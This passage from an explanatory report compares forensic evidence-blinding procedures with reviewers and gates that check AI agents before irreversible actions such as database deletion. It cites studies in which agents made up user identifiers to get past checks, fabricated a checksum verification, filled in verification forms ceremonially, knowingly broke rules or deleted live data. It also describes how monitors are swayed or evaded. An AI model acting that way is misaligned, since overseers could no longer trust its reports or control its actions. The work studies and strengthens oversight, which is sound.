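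The Netherlands Forensic Institute started earlier. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhof, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) describes ten firearms tests that outside parties submitted as regular cases from 2010. In *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (2018), examiners reached 53 conclusions under casework conditions, and none was misleading. Only 22 of these concerned cartridge cases from different guns, where a false identification was possible, so the true rate of false identifications could still be as high as 13%.

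Programmes like these measure how often a laboratory makes errors. They don't by themselves show that hiding context reduces those errors, since a laboratory could score just as well without hiding anything. To find out, a laboratory would have to run the same hidden tests with and without a procedure such as LSU.

### Why a better trial is difficult

No published trial appears to have made that comparison for LSU or LSU-E in casework. When the worksheet came out, CSAFE, the US research centre that funded it, was still looking for laboratories to help test how effective it was. Yet CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) says that LSU-E is "still effective when used at any point" in an analyst's work. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for ordering evidence, because completing the worksheet late can document what the examiner knew but can't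 undo its influence.

Errors are rare enough that a convincing trial would have to be large. Suppose LSU halved false identifications, from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

comparisons of non-matching samples in each group, and more if each examiner did many of them. Using difficult samples would raise the error rate and shrink the trial, but the result might not apply to routine cases. The trial would also need matching samples, to check that examiners weren't avoiding false identifications by missing true ones.

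The lack of such a trial matters in court. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed context management procedures. If those procedures don't make testimony more accurate, a completed worksheet makes an expert more persuasive but no more reliable.

A laboratory can adopt a precaution that takes little effort before there is proof that it works. Hiding a confession from a fingerprint examiner, for example, removes nothing the examiner needs. The case for adopting a procedure without proof is weaker when the procedure withholds useful information or forbids a correction.

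### Cost, delay and missing context

Cost is a common objection to these measures, but it varies between them. LSU mostly rearranges work that examiners already do and adds some documentation. A New Zealand agency tried blind checking in ten bloodstain cases, and in *Contextual information management*, Osborne and Taylor (2018) report wide agreement that it had minimal effect on staffing, cost or time. Ten cases are too few to show what would happen during a backlog. Houston's hidden tests take more work, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time employees. The toxicology section spent $28,901 on supplies in 2018, while no other section spent more than $400.

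Blinding is harder at crime scenes, because investigators can't dust or sample every surface and need some idea of what happened to decide where to look. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that guidelines and handbooks pay little attention to how expectations influence this search. Rapid tests could strengthen that influence, because an early result at the scene affects where investigators look next. Having a second examiner recheck the evidence blind, as is possible with a fingerprint, doesn't help with traces that the first investigator never collected. Investigators could still work without some information, such as a suspect's criminal record, and write down which explanations guided their search.

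Laboratories also have to agree on what is relevant, and analysts differ on this even within a discipline. The type of crime may help someone interpret bloodstains but has no bearing on whether two fingerprints match. It is safer for a laboratory to decide what is relevant to each task in advance, in its standard procedures, than to leave the decision to a case manager who already knows whom the police suspect. Written procedures also let outsiders criticise the rules the laboratory uses.

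The autopsy of George Floyd, whom a police officer killed by kneeling on his neck, shows how blinding can go wrong. The pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video beforehand, saying that this would avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021) argue in *Re: Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka* that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a pivotal starting point, which investigators should never ignore or hide. They recommend supplementing LSU-E with a thought experiment in which the examiner keeps the facts of the restraint but imagines a large Black man kneeling on a slight, handcuffed white woman. If the ruling on the death should be the same, the identities are irrelevant to it.

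The thought experiment helps sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but whoever does it must already know the case and may bring their own bias to it. LSU-E can also accommodate much of the criticism. Dror and colleagues say in the gunshot study that the aim is to think about the order of information, not to deprive practitioners of what they need. A pathologist could document the visible injuries, watch the video and then rule on the cause of death. This is safe only if the pathologist can return to the body, because the video may point to something they had no reason to look for in the first examination.

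In *History information management strategy for minimising biases and noise*, Shimizu and Dror (2023) propose extending LSU-E to medicine. A doctor would take a patient's history in separate parts, covering demographics, risks, exposures, detailed symptoms and social context, instead of following the most striking symptom. In one of their examples, a man's unexplained fever and pain made sense once he mentioned eating bear meat on holiday, which had given him a parasitic infection. They concede that the method can take time and needs further research. The example also shows the risk of delaying context too long, since a doctor might easily have considered the decisive fact irrelevant.

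## Ordering and blinding evidence for AI agents

An operator could apply the forensic order when an agent is about to delete a database. A second model would identify the database before reading the reason for deleting it. No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure on irreversible actions. The closest experiments had models compare texts, rank genes or grade other agents' work, and they support some parts of the procedure much better than others.

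### A worked proposal for the test-copy database

The proposed procedure below applies LSU-E to the agent that believes a database is a test copy. It has not been tested. Its reviewer is a fresh instance of a language model whose prompt contains nothing from the agent's session.

1. The agent submits its deletion command. An ordinary program takes the database's address from the command and runs a fixed list of read-only queries there. They return the host, the connected applications, the row counts and the time of the last write.
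2. The reviewer receives only these results, with a code in place of the database's name, and answers a neutral question: which environment is this? It records "live", "test copy" or "cannot tell", along with the facts it relied on. The program stores this record where neither model can edit it.
3. The program reveals the name, the user's request in the user's own words and, last, the agent's summary. The reviewer may revise its answer but must log a reason, and the first record stays.
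4. The deletion goes ahead only if the first record and any revision are both "test copy" and the user asked for that test copy to go. In every other case a person decides.

The table rates each item on the LSU-E worksheet's scale, where low numbers are better. The ratings are illustrative.

| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host and connected applications | 2 | 1 | 1 | First |
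| Time of last write | 1 | 1 | 1 | First |
| Row counts | 1 | 1 | 3 | First |
| Database name | 4 | 3 | 2 | After the first record |
| User's request | 4 | 3 | 1 | After the first record |
| Agent's summary | 5 | 4 | 3 | Last |
| Another reviewer's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Never |

Row counts rate poorly on relevance because a copy made last night has nearly as many rows as the original. The time of the last write is more useful. Suppose 95% of live databases have received a write in the past hour, compared with 5% of test copies. A write four minutes ago then makes the odds that the database is live 19 times higher. If the agent's beliefs are wrong 2% of the time, as in the earlier example, the odds rise from 2:98 to 38:98, a 28% chance that the database is live. The expected loss from deleting it would be about $140,000, so a person should check even if the reviewer is unsure.

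In the PocketOS case, this procedure would probably have stopped the deletion for either of two reasons. A query would have linked the volume to production, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The Prisma case is harder, because the program would have had to recognise that a comparison command would delete data.

Chhabra's *TECHNIQUES FOR PREVENTING ANCHORING BIAS IN AI INVESTIGATIVE ANALYSIS* describes a similar design for models that investigate incidents. One component separates the evidence from information about who was responsible. The model must form a hypothesis from the evidence alone, and the system stores it before revealing the rest. A log records later corrections without altering the original hypothesis. The disclosure reports no results.

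### Access to the evidence is not enough

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone else's opinion can sway a reviewer that is able to check the live system for itself. Four models graded other agents' work and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each model graded a run three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then graded the same run three more times with one sentence added, which claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

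The false sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one run, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been migrated but still marked the run as a failure. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

A panel of three models classified the judges' harmful reversals. In 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by the other Claude judge, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion in its own words and then overrode it. This is the most useful result for the proposal, because a stored first record would have preserved many of those correct conclusions. The two smaller judges more often stopped searching early or made up supporting evidence, and a record made before they read the note should help with that too.

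Brown and colleagues nevertheless argue against blinding, because the same sentence sometimes corrected a judge's mistake. It overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts and 30% of its incorrect ones. A one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals to 5%, but also cut the helpful ones to 12%. Only about a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation, and the rest were right by luck or deference.

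Suppose a judge is right with probability *a* on its own, the earlier verdict is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. At these rates, reading the earlier verdict lowers the judge's accuracy when

0.18 · *a* · (1 − *r*) > 0.30 · (1 − *a*) · *r*

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this holds when *r* is below about 71%. An agent whose beliefs about databases are right 98% of the time is well above that threshold, so a reviewer that reads the agent's summary first would make fewer mistakes overall.

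But accuracy is the wrong measure here, because the reviewer is there for the 2% of cases in which the agent is wrong. Suppose the reviewer alone catches 95% of those errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of real test copies, like the query in the earlier example. If the summary overturned 18% of its correct alarms, the expected loss would grow by

0.02 × 0.95 × 0.18 × $500,000 = $1,710

per deletion. Correcting 30% of the false alarms, at $20 each, would save 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.30 × $20, or 59 cents. The rates come from a different task, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to reverse the conclusion. Blinding the first stage and revealing the summary later also keeps whatever useful information the summary contains.

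### Hiding a fact and asking a model to ignore it

Telling the reviewer to disregard the agent's opinion would be simpler than hiding it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, both old models, 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision appeared with eight combinations of race and gender, and once with neither mentioned.

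The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from those the same model gave without the information. The unit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a "yes", so a distance of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 4.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
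| Judge only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The instructions did partly reduce the average advantage of some groups over others, and a large distance may not change a decision, since odds of 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1 both produce a "yes". But the models were bad at imagining what they would have answered without the information. The last row is especially relevant because the redacted text was in the prompt and the model still couldn't judge it as if it had never read the original.

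Consulting a blinded copy of the model worked better. Christian and Mazor sent the redacted case to a fresh instance and gave its answer to the instance that had the full case. The differences between groups were then no longer significant. That result is partly guaranteed, since a model that copies the blind answer will match it, but the experiment also showed that both models mostly adopted the blind answer.

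The models were much less reliable at arranging the blinding themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they consulted a copy of themselves in at most 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the prompts it wrote for the copy, and Qwen did so in 65% to 78%. The proposal therefore uses an ordinary program to prepare the reviewer's evidence.

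In a second experiment, the models judged 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 followed its blind copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call this knowing favouritism. The model had the unbiased answer in its prompt when it departed from it, but that doesn't establish that it recognised its own answer as favouritism. Either way, a reviewer that can overrule its own blind record may do so more often when the record is inconvenient for the user. The proposal therefore lets the blind record block a deletion even if the reviewer later reverses its judgment.

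### A blinded reviewer in use

Anthropic uses a form of blinding in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews risky commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When the reviewer was given both the explanations and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Hiding the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

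Because this reviewer doesn't see tool results, it can tell that the agent ran a required query but not whether the answer supported the deletion. Anthropic acknowledges that when the user never named a particular job, the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or invented it.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing evidence. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work. This resembles the first stage of the proposal because the information describes the system's actual state rather than the agent's account of it. However, the reviewer still reads the user's request at the same time, so Anthropic's design uses blinding but not ordering.

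In the original tests, the reviewer let through 17% of 52 real dangerous actions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not approved overwriting the project's history.

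Comparing the record with the request may therefore be harder than identifying the database. An operator could make the comparison easier by requiring the request to name both the database and its environment. The request must also come from the user. Anthropic notes that when one agent delegates to another, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, and the task then looks fully authorised.

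### What names and questions give away

A database's name, such as "orders-test-old", can create an expectation about the database. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, measured how much names affect a model's analysis. The protocol replaces each name with a consistent code, shuffles the rows and compares the result with an unblinded run. Claude received numerical data on 100 genes for each of four cancers and ranked the best 20 drug targets.

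When Claude could see gene names, it ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs that act on it, though the data did not mention those drugs. KRAS came fifth when a code replaced its name. On average, about three of the top 20 genes (16%) changed, and well-known genes tended to rank higher when Claude could see their names.

Each version ran only once per cancer, so variation between runs may explain some of the changes. A second test, on the shares of about 500 large companies, used five random seeds. Revealing the ticker symbols changed seven of the 20 picks on average. That test didn't compare two blind runs either, but a few companies moved in the same direction with most of the five seeds, which is harder to attribute to random variation.

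Cuccarese claims only that the comparison shows how much the model relied on the supplied data, not that blind rankings are more accurate. Both versions found all 11 approved targets, so the results couldn't have shown an improvement on known targets. An operator could use the same comparison to test an agent by running the reviewer with the database's real name and with a code in its place, then counting how often the verdict changes.

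Removing the name may not hide it. Cuccarese points out that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS. File paths, account names and the rows themselves could similarly reveal a database's name. But some of those clues are legitimate evidence. Customer addresses that all end in "example.com" suggest test data, and removing them would make the reviewer worse at its job. The first stage has to hide what somebody expects the answer to be, but not the answer itself, which the reviewer is supposed to work out.

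The wording of a question can reveal the answer the agent expects. Brown and colleagues found that asserting a fault swayed a judge far more than asking it to check for one, and that confident wording swayed it more than tentative wording. "Which environment is this?" is therefore better than "Confirm that this is a test copy." But if a reviewer is asked even the neutral question only before deletions, it can infer that one is planned.

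An evidence line-up would address this problem. The program could show the reviewer the target along with four databases whose status the operator already knows, and ask it to classify all five without telling it which one the agent wants to delete. If the reviewer labels a known live database as a test copy, the operator will know it has made an error and can halt the process. Like the rest of the proposal, the method is untested for agents, but it would take only a few more queries.

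### A record beside the evidence, not in its place

*Proof-Before-Preference* is a procedure that makes a model finalize its evidence before giving a verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested it on model judges that compare two summaries of a document. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with a quotation to support each, and cannot change them afterward. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone, and the scores decide the ranking.

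The judges were five small open models. In most tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. The researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them. Judges that gave a verdict directly changed it 76% to 85% of the time after the correction. Those that considered the four criteria but didn't lock any notes did no better. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference changed their verdict 5% to 22% of the time.

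This is encouraging, but ties explain some of it. With no labels, judges using the procedure declared a tie in 82% to 94% of cases, while judges that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A judge that calls every pair a tie will never change its verdict. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but the test is weak evidence of whether such a judge can recognise a real difference, which a database reviewer must do. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Their procedure also orders the steps without hiding anything, because the judge can see the labels while it writes its notes.

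*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) used pairs with real differences and found that locking the evidence did harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared 1,500 pairs of answers for which people had already stated a preference. In one version, a single call listed the evidence and chose an answer. In another, the first call listed the evidence without choosing, and a second call used that list to choose an answer without seeing the answers themselves.

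| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people, answers in view | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Agreed with people, record only | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Extra verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | 9.5 points | 8.0 points |

Assessing the two answers separately and then comparing the assessments produced even lower agreement. Singh suggests that the record omits information the second call can't recover. The experiment can't confirm this, because it added a call, froze the record and removed the answers together. But asking for evidence did no harm on its own, so some part of the separation caused the problem.

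The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they measured different things. Tapwal and colleagues measured resistance to misleading labels, and their published prompts keep the document and summaries in view. Singh measured agreement with people's preferences after removing the originals. A locked record can protect a judge from outside influence even if it summarizes the evidence poorly.

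In the database example, the reviewer should therefore still have the query results when it reads the request. A record of "recently active" could hide that the only recent write came from a nightly backup job. For the same reason, anyone who has to settle a disagreement also needs the results.

### Which parts of the order to fix

Reviewers' decisions can also change with the order of the evidence, even when that order is arbitrary. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) tested seven models on 98 proposed actions, each of which the model could allow, block or refer to the user. When given the same evidence in different orders, six of the models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh did so on 7%. Repeating the same order rarely changed a decision, so randomness in the models' answers explains little of this. The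 percentages count any change across as many as eleven orders, so decisions would differ less often between two particular orders.

Always presenting the evidence in the same order would make an agent's decisions repeatable but no less arbitrary. Depending on the model, the standard order gave a different decision from most other orders on 2% to 48% of proposals. The agent could instead see the evidence in three random orders and act only if its three decisions agree. When Bounite and Iklassov simulated this from their recorded decisions, two separate evaluations contradicted each other on 0% to 2% of proposals, down from 3% to 47% with a single order. The three decisions disagreed on 5% to 65% of proposals, which would go to a person. The proposals had no known right answers, so these figures measure consistency, not correctness.

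The proposal can combine a fixed order with shuffling. The reviewer should always see the state of the database before the request, since there is a reason for that order, but the program can shuffle items within each stage, such as the row counts and the last write. The agent requesting the deletion should control neither the order nor the shuffling. If inconsistent answers are sent to a person at $20 each, a reviewer that contradicts itself 5% of the time adds an average of $1 per deletion, and one that contradicts itself 65% of the time adds $13. Both costs are small compared with a possible loss of $500,000, though people who receive too many of these questions may stop reading them carefully.

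Putting the request last could give it too much influence, because whatever came last seemed to carry the most weight in the guilt ratings and the gunshot experiment described earlier. A reviewer could likewise identify the database correctly, then shift its judgement towards the request. If only its final verdict counted, the forensic order might make the decision worse.

### Where agents differ from examiners

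Some obstacles that forensic laboratories face don't apply to AI agents. An examiner can't forget a confession they have heard about, but an operator can start a fresh instance of an agent that never received that information. The operator can then run the same case with and without the information, keep everything else equal, and see what changed. Large samples are also easier to collect. A trial of linear sequential unmasking (LSU) would need about 2,300 non-matching comparisons in each group, which is daunting for a laboratory, while Singh collected 24,000 judgments for one paper.

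The proposal can therefore be tested directly on a large set of simulated databases, half of them live and half test copies. One group of reviewers would see all the evidence at once, and another would go through the two stages. The main results would be the share of live databases deleted and the share of test copies not deleted.

Agents also collect their own evidence, which creates a problem that fingerprint examiners mostly don't have. If the agent chooses what to show the reviewer, the reviewer inherits its selective search. A fixed list of queries prevents that but can't anticipate everything. For example, a list written for databases would not have revealed the Windows junction that led a cleanup script into the original project.

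The reviewer could ask for further read-only queries, preferably before it learns what anyone expects. In Brown's experiment, Claude judges that investigated longer after reading the false note were slightly more likely to defer to it (a correlation of about 0.2), though difficult cases could have caused both the longer search and the wrong verdict. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a reviewer could undo such a note's influence by searching more after reading it.

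Copies of one model are also likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the agent's errors. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

But if the second misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, they both miss

0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above measured how often copies share an error. In the running example, one such reviewer leaves an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.10 × $500,000 = $1,000 per deletion. An independent second reviewer would cut this to $100, while the similar one would cut it only to $800. That reduction is still worth a few cents of computing, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of eight.

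Blinding the second reviewer to the first one's verdict removes one cause of shared error, but both can still make the same mistake if they share training or evidence. If a live database has been quiet for a month and its query results look just like a test copy's, every copy of the reviewer will probably misclassify it, regardless of order. A model from another developer might fail on different cases, although the false note swayed all four of Brown's judges, which came from three model families. Comparing the address with the operator's list of production databases is a better second check, because mistakes in that list don't depend on how a model reads evidence.

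Blinding also doesn't help when an agent knows it is breaking a rule, as some of the models in Anthropic's monitoring apparently did, because the agent has no mistaken belief for the evidence to correct. A separate reviewer could still block a deletion the agent proposes, but only if the agent cannot run the command without the reviewer's approval.

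## Gates that block an action until the check is done

An instruction to check works only if it is still in the agent's prompt and the agent applies it at the right moment. A gate is a control outside the agent that blocks an action until a stated condition holds. Every relevant command must pass through the program that enforces this rule, so the rule still applies if a summary of the agent's context omits it or the agent argues that it doesn't apply. But a gate tests only its own condition, and a badly chosen one can block harmless work or allow a disastrous action.

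### One gate, step by step

Reddy and colleagues put gates in front of the simulated airline's tools, which otherwise carry out any well-formed command. When the agent tries to cancel a reservation, the gate works like this:

1. A program intercepts the command before the cancellation tool receives it.
2. The program looks up the reservation in the airline's database, including the fare, the booking time, any insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.
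3. It compares these facts with the cancellation rules, which the researchers wrote out as code.
4. If the rules allow the cancellation, the tool runs as usual. If not, the database stays unchanged and the agent receives the reason, so it can try something else.

Some gates can also refer the decision to a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does this after its automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session.

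The second step protects against false information because the facts come from the database. In one task, the customer makes a false claim to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without it did so at most once in 16. A gate that accepts the agent's claims without checking them is much weaker. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) found that models got past a mandatory identity check by making up user identifiers.

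Another of Reddy's gates blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read in the current session. It requires only that the agent read the record, so a ceremonial check satisfies it, because the gate can't detect whether the agent used what it read. The cancellation gate is the better design wherever a program can evaluate the rule, because it does the checking itself and works regardless of what the agent read or believed.

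A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. If one of Reddy's gates crashes, the command goes through, which is the wrong choice for an irreversible action. In the running example, a deletion has a 2% chance of hitting a live $500,000 database. Letting that command through unchecked has an expected loss of $10,000, while asking a person costs $20.

### Tests of rule-based gates

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on 50 airline tasks, five times each. Four gates raised its success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a repeat with three times as many runs. The share of tasks it completed correctly in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test.

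All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks stopped changes that the task required. The cancellation gate was also the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. Operators therefore have to test each gate separately, since a faulty one can block necessary actions.

The experiment's findings are limited because the researchers used the same tasks to write and test the gates, and didn't try stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the gain may also come from the reason the gate returns, which the agent can use to fix the problem.

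Stopping a bad action doesn't complete the task. In one airline task, the agent repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five runs. Sah's gates intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and successfully. After a block, they recovered in 21% of cases at best. Sah tested only two small models, and Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) caution in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that this result rests on a single study. A low completion rate is also less worrying for irreversible actions, because a person can finish an abandoned task but can't restore deleted data that has no backup.

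Althoubi's gate tests whether a shell command is valid, not whether a policy permits it. In a test on 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones. The checks of syntax and of whether the program exists caught half of the errors and never flagged a valid command. Every false alarm came from the check of a command's options, which relied on incomplete help texts. Althoubi therefore suggests that the first two checks should block a command and the options check should only warn. The study created the invalid commands by deliberately damaging valid ones, so the catch rate for agents' real errors may differ.

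Althoubi also tested edits to Python files. Edits that identified their target by line number silently changed the wrong lines 99.1% of the time when the file had shifted by one line. Edits that had to match quoted code exactly failed harmlessly instead. A stricter editing tool that refuses ambiguous matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for a more permissive tool.

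Deletion tools could use the same idea. A command that contains only a volume's identifier is like an edit that contains only a line number. The tool could also require the agent to state which environment the volume belongs to, and check the answer against its own records. An agent that mistook a production volume for a staging one would write "staging", and the command would fail.

### Gates that use a model

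Code can't easily determine whether a customer has agreed to a change or which problem they are describing. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a gate that combines code with a model. A language model turns the written policy into code and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records and a second model answers the questions with probabilities. The gate objects only if the code finds a violation or the answers break the policy. A "no" counts only at 95% confidence or more.

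With JevAct, the share of telecom tasks completed in all three runs rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. On airline tasks, it rose for four of six agents and fell for two. The telecom gains may have little to do with preventing dangerous actions, since the main failure on those tasks was giving up too early, and JevAct has a separate check for that. The gains also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

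One experiment separated the parts of the airline gate, using GPT-4.1 and a single run of each of the 50 tasks:

| Version of the gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Objects once to every change, without checking it | 50% |
| Model's answers only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and model | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from the code, and the last two rows differ by only two tasks. Merely making GPT-4.1 reconsider didn't help. For gpt-oss-120b, a gate that objected without checking anything worked as well as the full gate, so the benefit came from a second attempt.

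JevAct also stops checking after two objections to a proposed change, so the agent's next proposal goes through. That limit keeps a customer's conversation moving, but a gate on irreversible actions should end in a refusal or a question to a person.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) supervises the whole procedure instead of the final action by turning a policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies which steps the log supports and gives the agent its next step. With GPT-5.4, the average share of tasks completed in all four runs rose from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. The small gain in the simulated shop could be due to chance.

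Kang and colleagues also checked the order of events in 160 telecom runs, because final results can hide skipped steps. The agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 56.2% of runs with the guide, 17.5% without it and 13.1% with a gate that inspected only proposed changes. The gate came too late to fix steps the agent should have taken earlier. A bank has the same problem with the notice required by Regulation E, because blocking the dispute at the end can't make up for a notice that was due at the start of the conversation. A rule to verify before deleting is easier to enforce, because the agent doesn't break it until the deletion runs.

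Kang and colleagues also tried putting the graph in the agent's own prompt and removing the outside supervisor. The agent succeeded in all four runs on one of the 19 telecom tasks that required a change, the same as with no graph. With the supervisor, it did so on 13. This is the best evidence here that telling an agent the procedure is less effective than supervising it from outside. But the supervisor mostly gives advice. It blocks one unauthorised change after each customer message, and if the agent immediately repeats the command, the change goes through. The supervisor also adds about $0.40 to the cost of each conversation.

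A model-based gate has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. The fast first stage of Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. That may suit routine coding, but not the database deletion. If these rates applied there, the expected loss would be $1,700 with both stages (0.02 × 0.17 × $500,000) and $660 with the first stage alone, plus less than $2 for false alarms at $20 each. Operators should accept many more false alarms for irreversible actions than for ordinary ones.

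### What a gate can't see

Some policies depend on the history of a case. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks a policy. In one example, an insurer must refer any account with more than $250,000 in past losses to a manager. A gate checks an account when its recorded losses are $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds $75,000, bringing the total to $285,000, but nothing checks it again. In another example, an agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day, and it makes three purchases of $90, for a total of $270.

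Kurady and colleagues argue that no check confined to a single step can catch such violations, however accurate it is. They support this with reasoning and worked cases rather than an experiment. The argument is correct as long as the gate has access only to the current step. The remedy is to give the gate more information. A purchasing gate that adds up the day's payments from the company's ledger would stop the third purchase. For the insurer, the gate has to run again just before the quote goes out. A database check can become outdated in the same way if someone connects a live application to a test copy after the agent has verified it, so the gate should check the facts immediately before the deletion.

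*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file it built from raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The monitor detected 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier events. When used as a gate, it cut the forbidden actions that one small model carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. When part of the record was missing, the gate blocked cases it couldn't decide, and only 76.7% of harmless tasks finished.

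Valid commands aimed at the wrong target are harder to catch because they pass a validity check. JevAct has a similar gap. Its questions covered the airline's policy but not what the customer wanted, and 42 of 101 incorrect changes in one sample failed none of them. A gate can confirm that a reservation is eligible for cancellation even when the customer meant a different one. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Requiring the request to name the exact target, as suggested for the database reviewer, would guard against this.

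Agents can also satisfy a gate by completing its paperwork without doing the check. *Evaluation Theater* found that a gate requiring agents to address all the evidence passed sound and unsound decisions alike. If an operator adds an "environment verified: yes" field to a deletion form, agents will probably fill it in whether or not they have checked the environment.

### Verification status as data

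A form is more useful if a program can check its contents. Hu shows that ordinary text isn't enough. Monitoring models read a request for a risky action and a note saying that another agent considered it authorised. When the note marked this claim as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the actions and Qwen2.5-14B approved 9%. Without the marking, they approved 60% and 98%. Models that compressed notes for later use lost the unverified status in 36% to 90% of cases.

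Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims didn't reliably solve the problem, because some stayed vulnerable and others refused legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data. For the database, the record might have separate fields for the claim that it is a test copy, the claim's status, the supporting query and the time of that query. An ordinary program can then refuse any deletion unless the claim's status is "verified", without relying on a summary to preserve that status.

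The agent must not be able to set the check's status itself. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which each claim carries a pointer to its source. A program retrieves the source before anything relies on the claim, and rejects the claim if retrieval fails. A fabricated checksum verification, like Mythos 5's, would fail this test if no stored result supported it.

### A person as the gate

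Many agent programs ask the user to approve risky commands. Users nearly always agree. Anthropic has published approval rates of 93% and, in August 2026, 97% for Claude Code. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if 2% were bad.

Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

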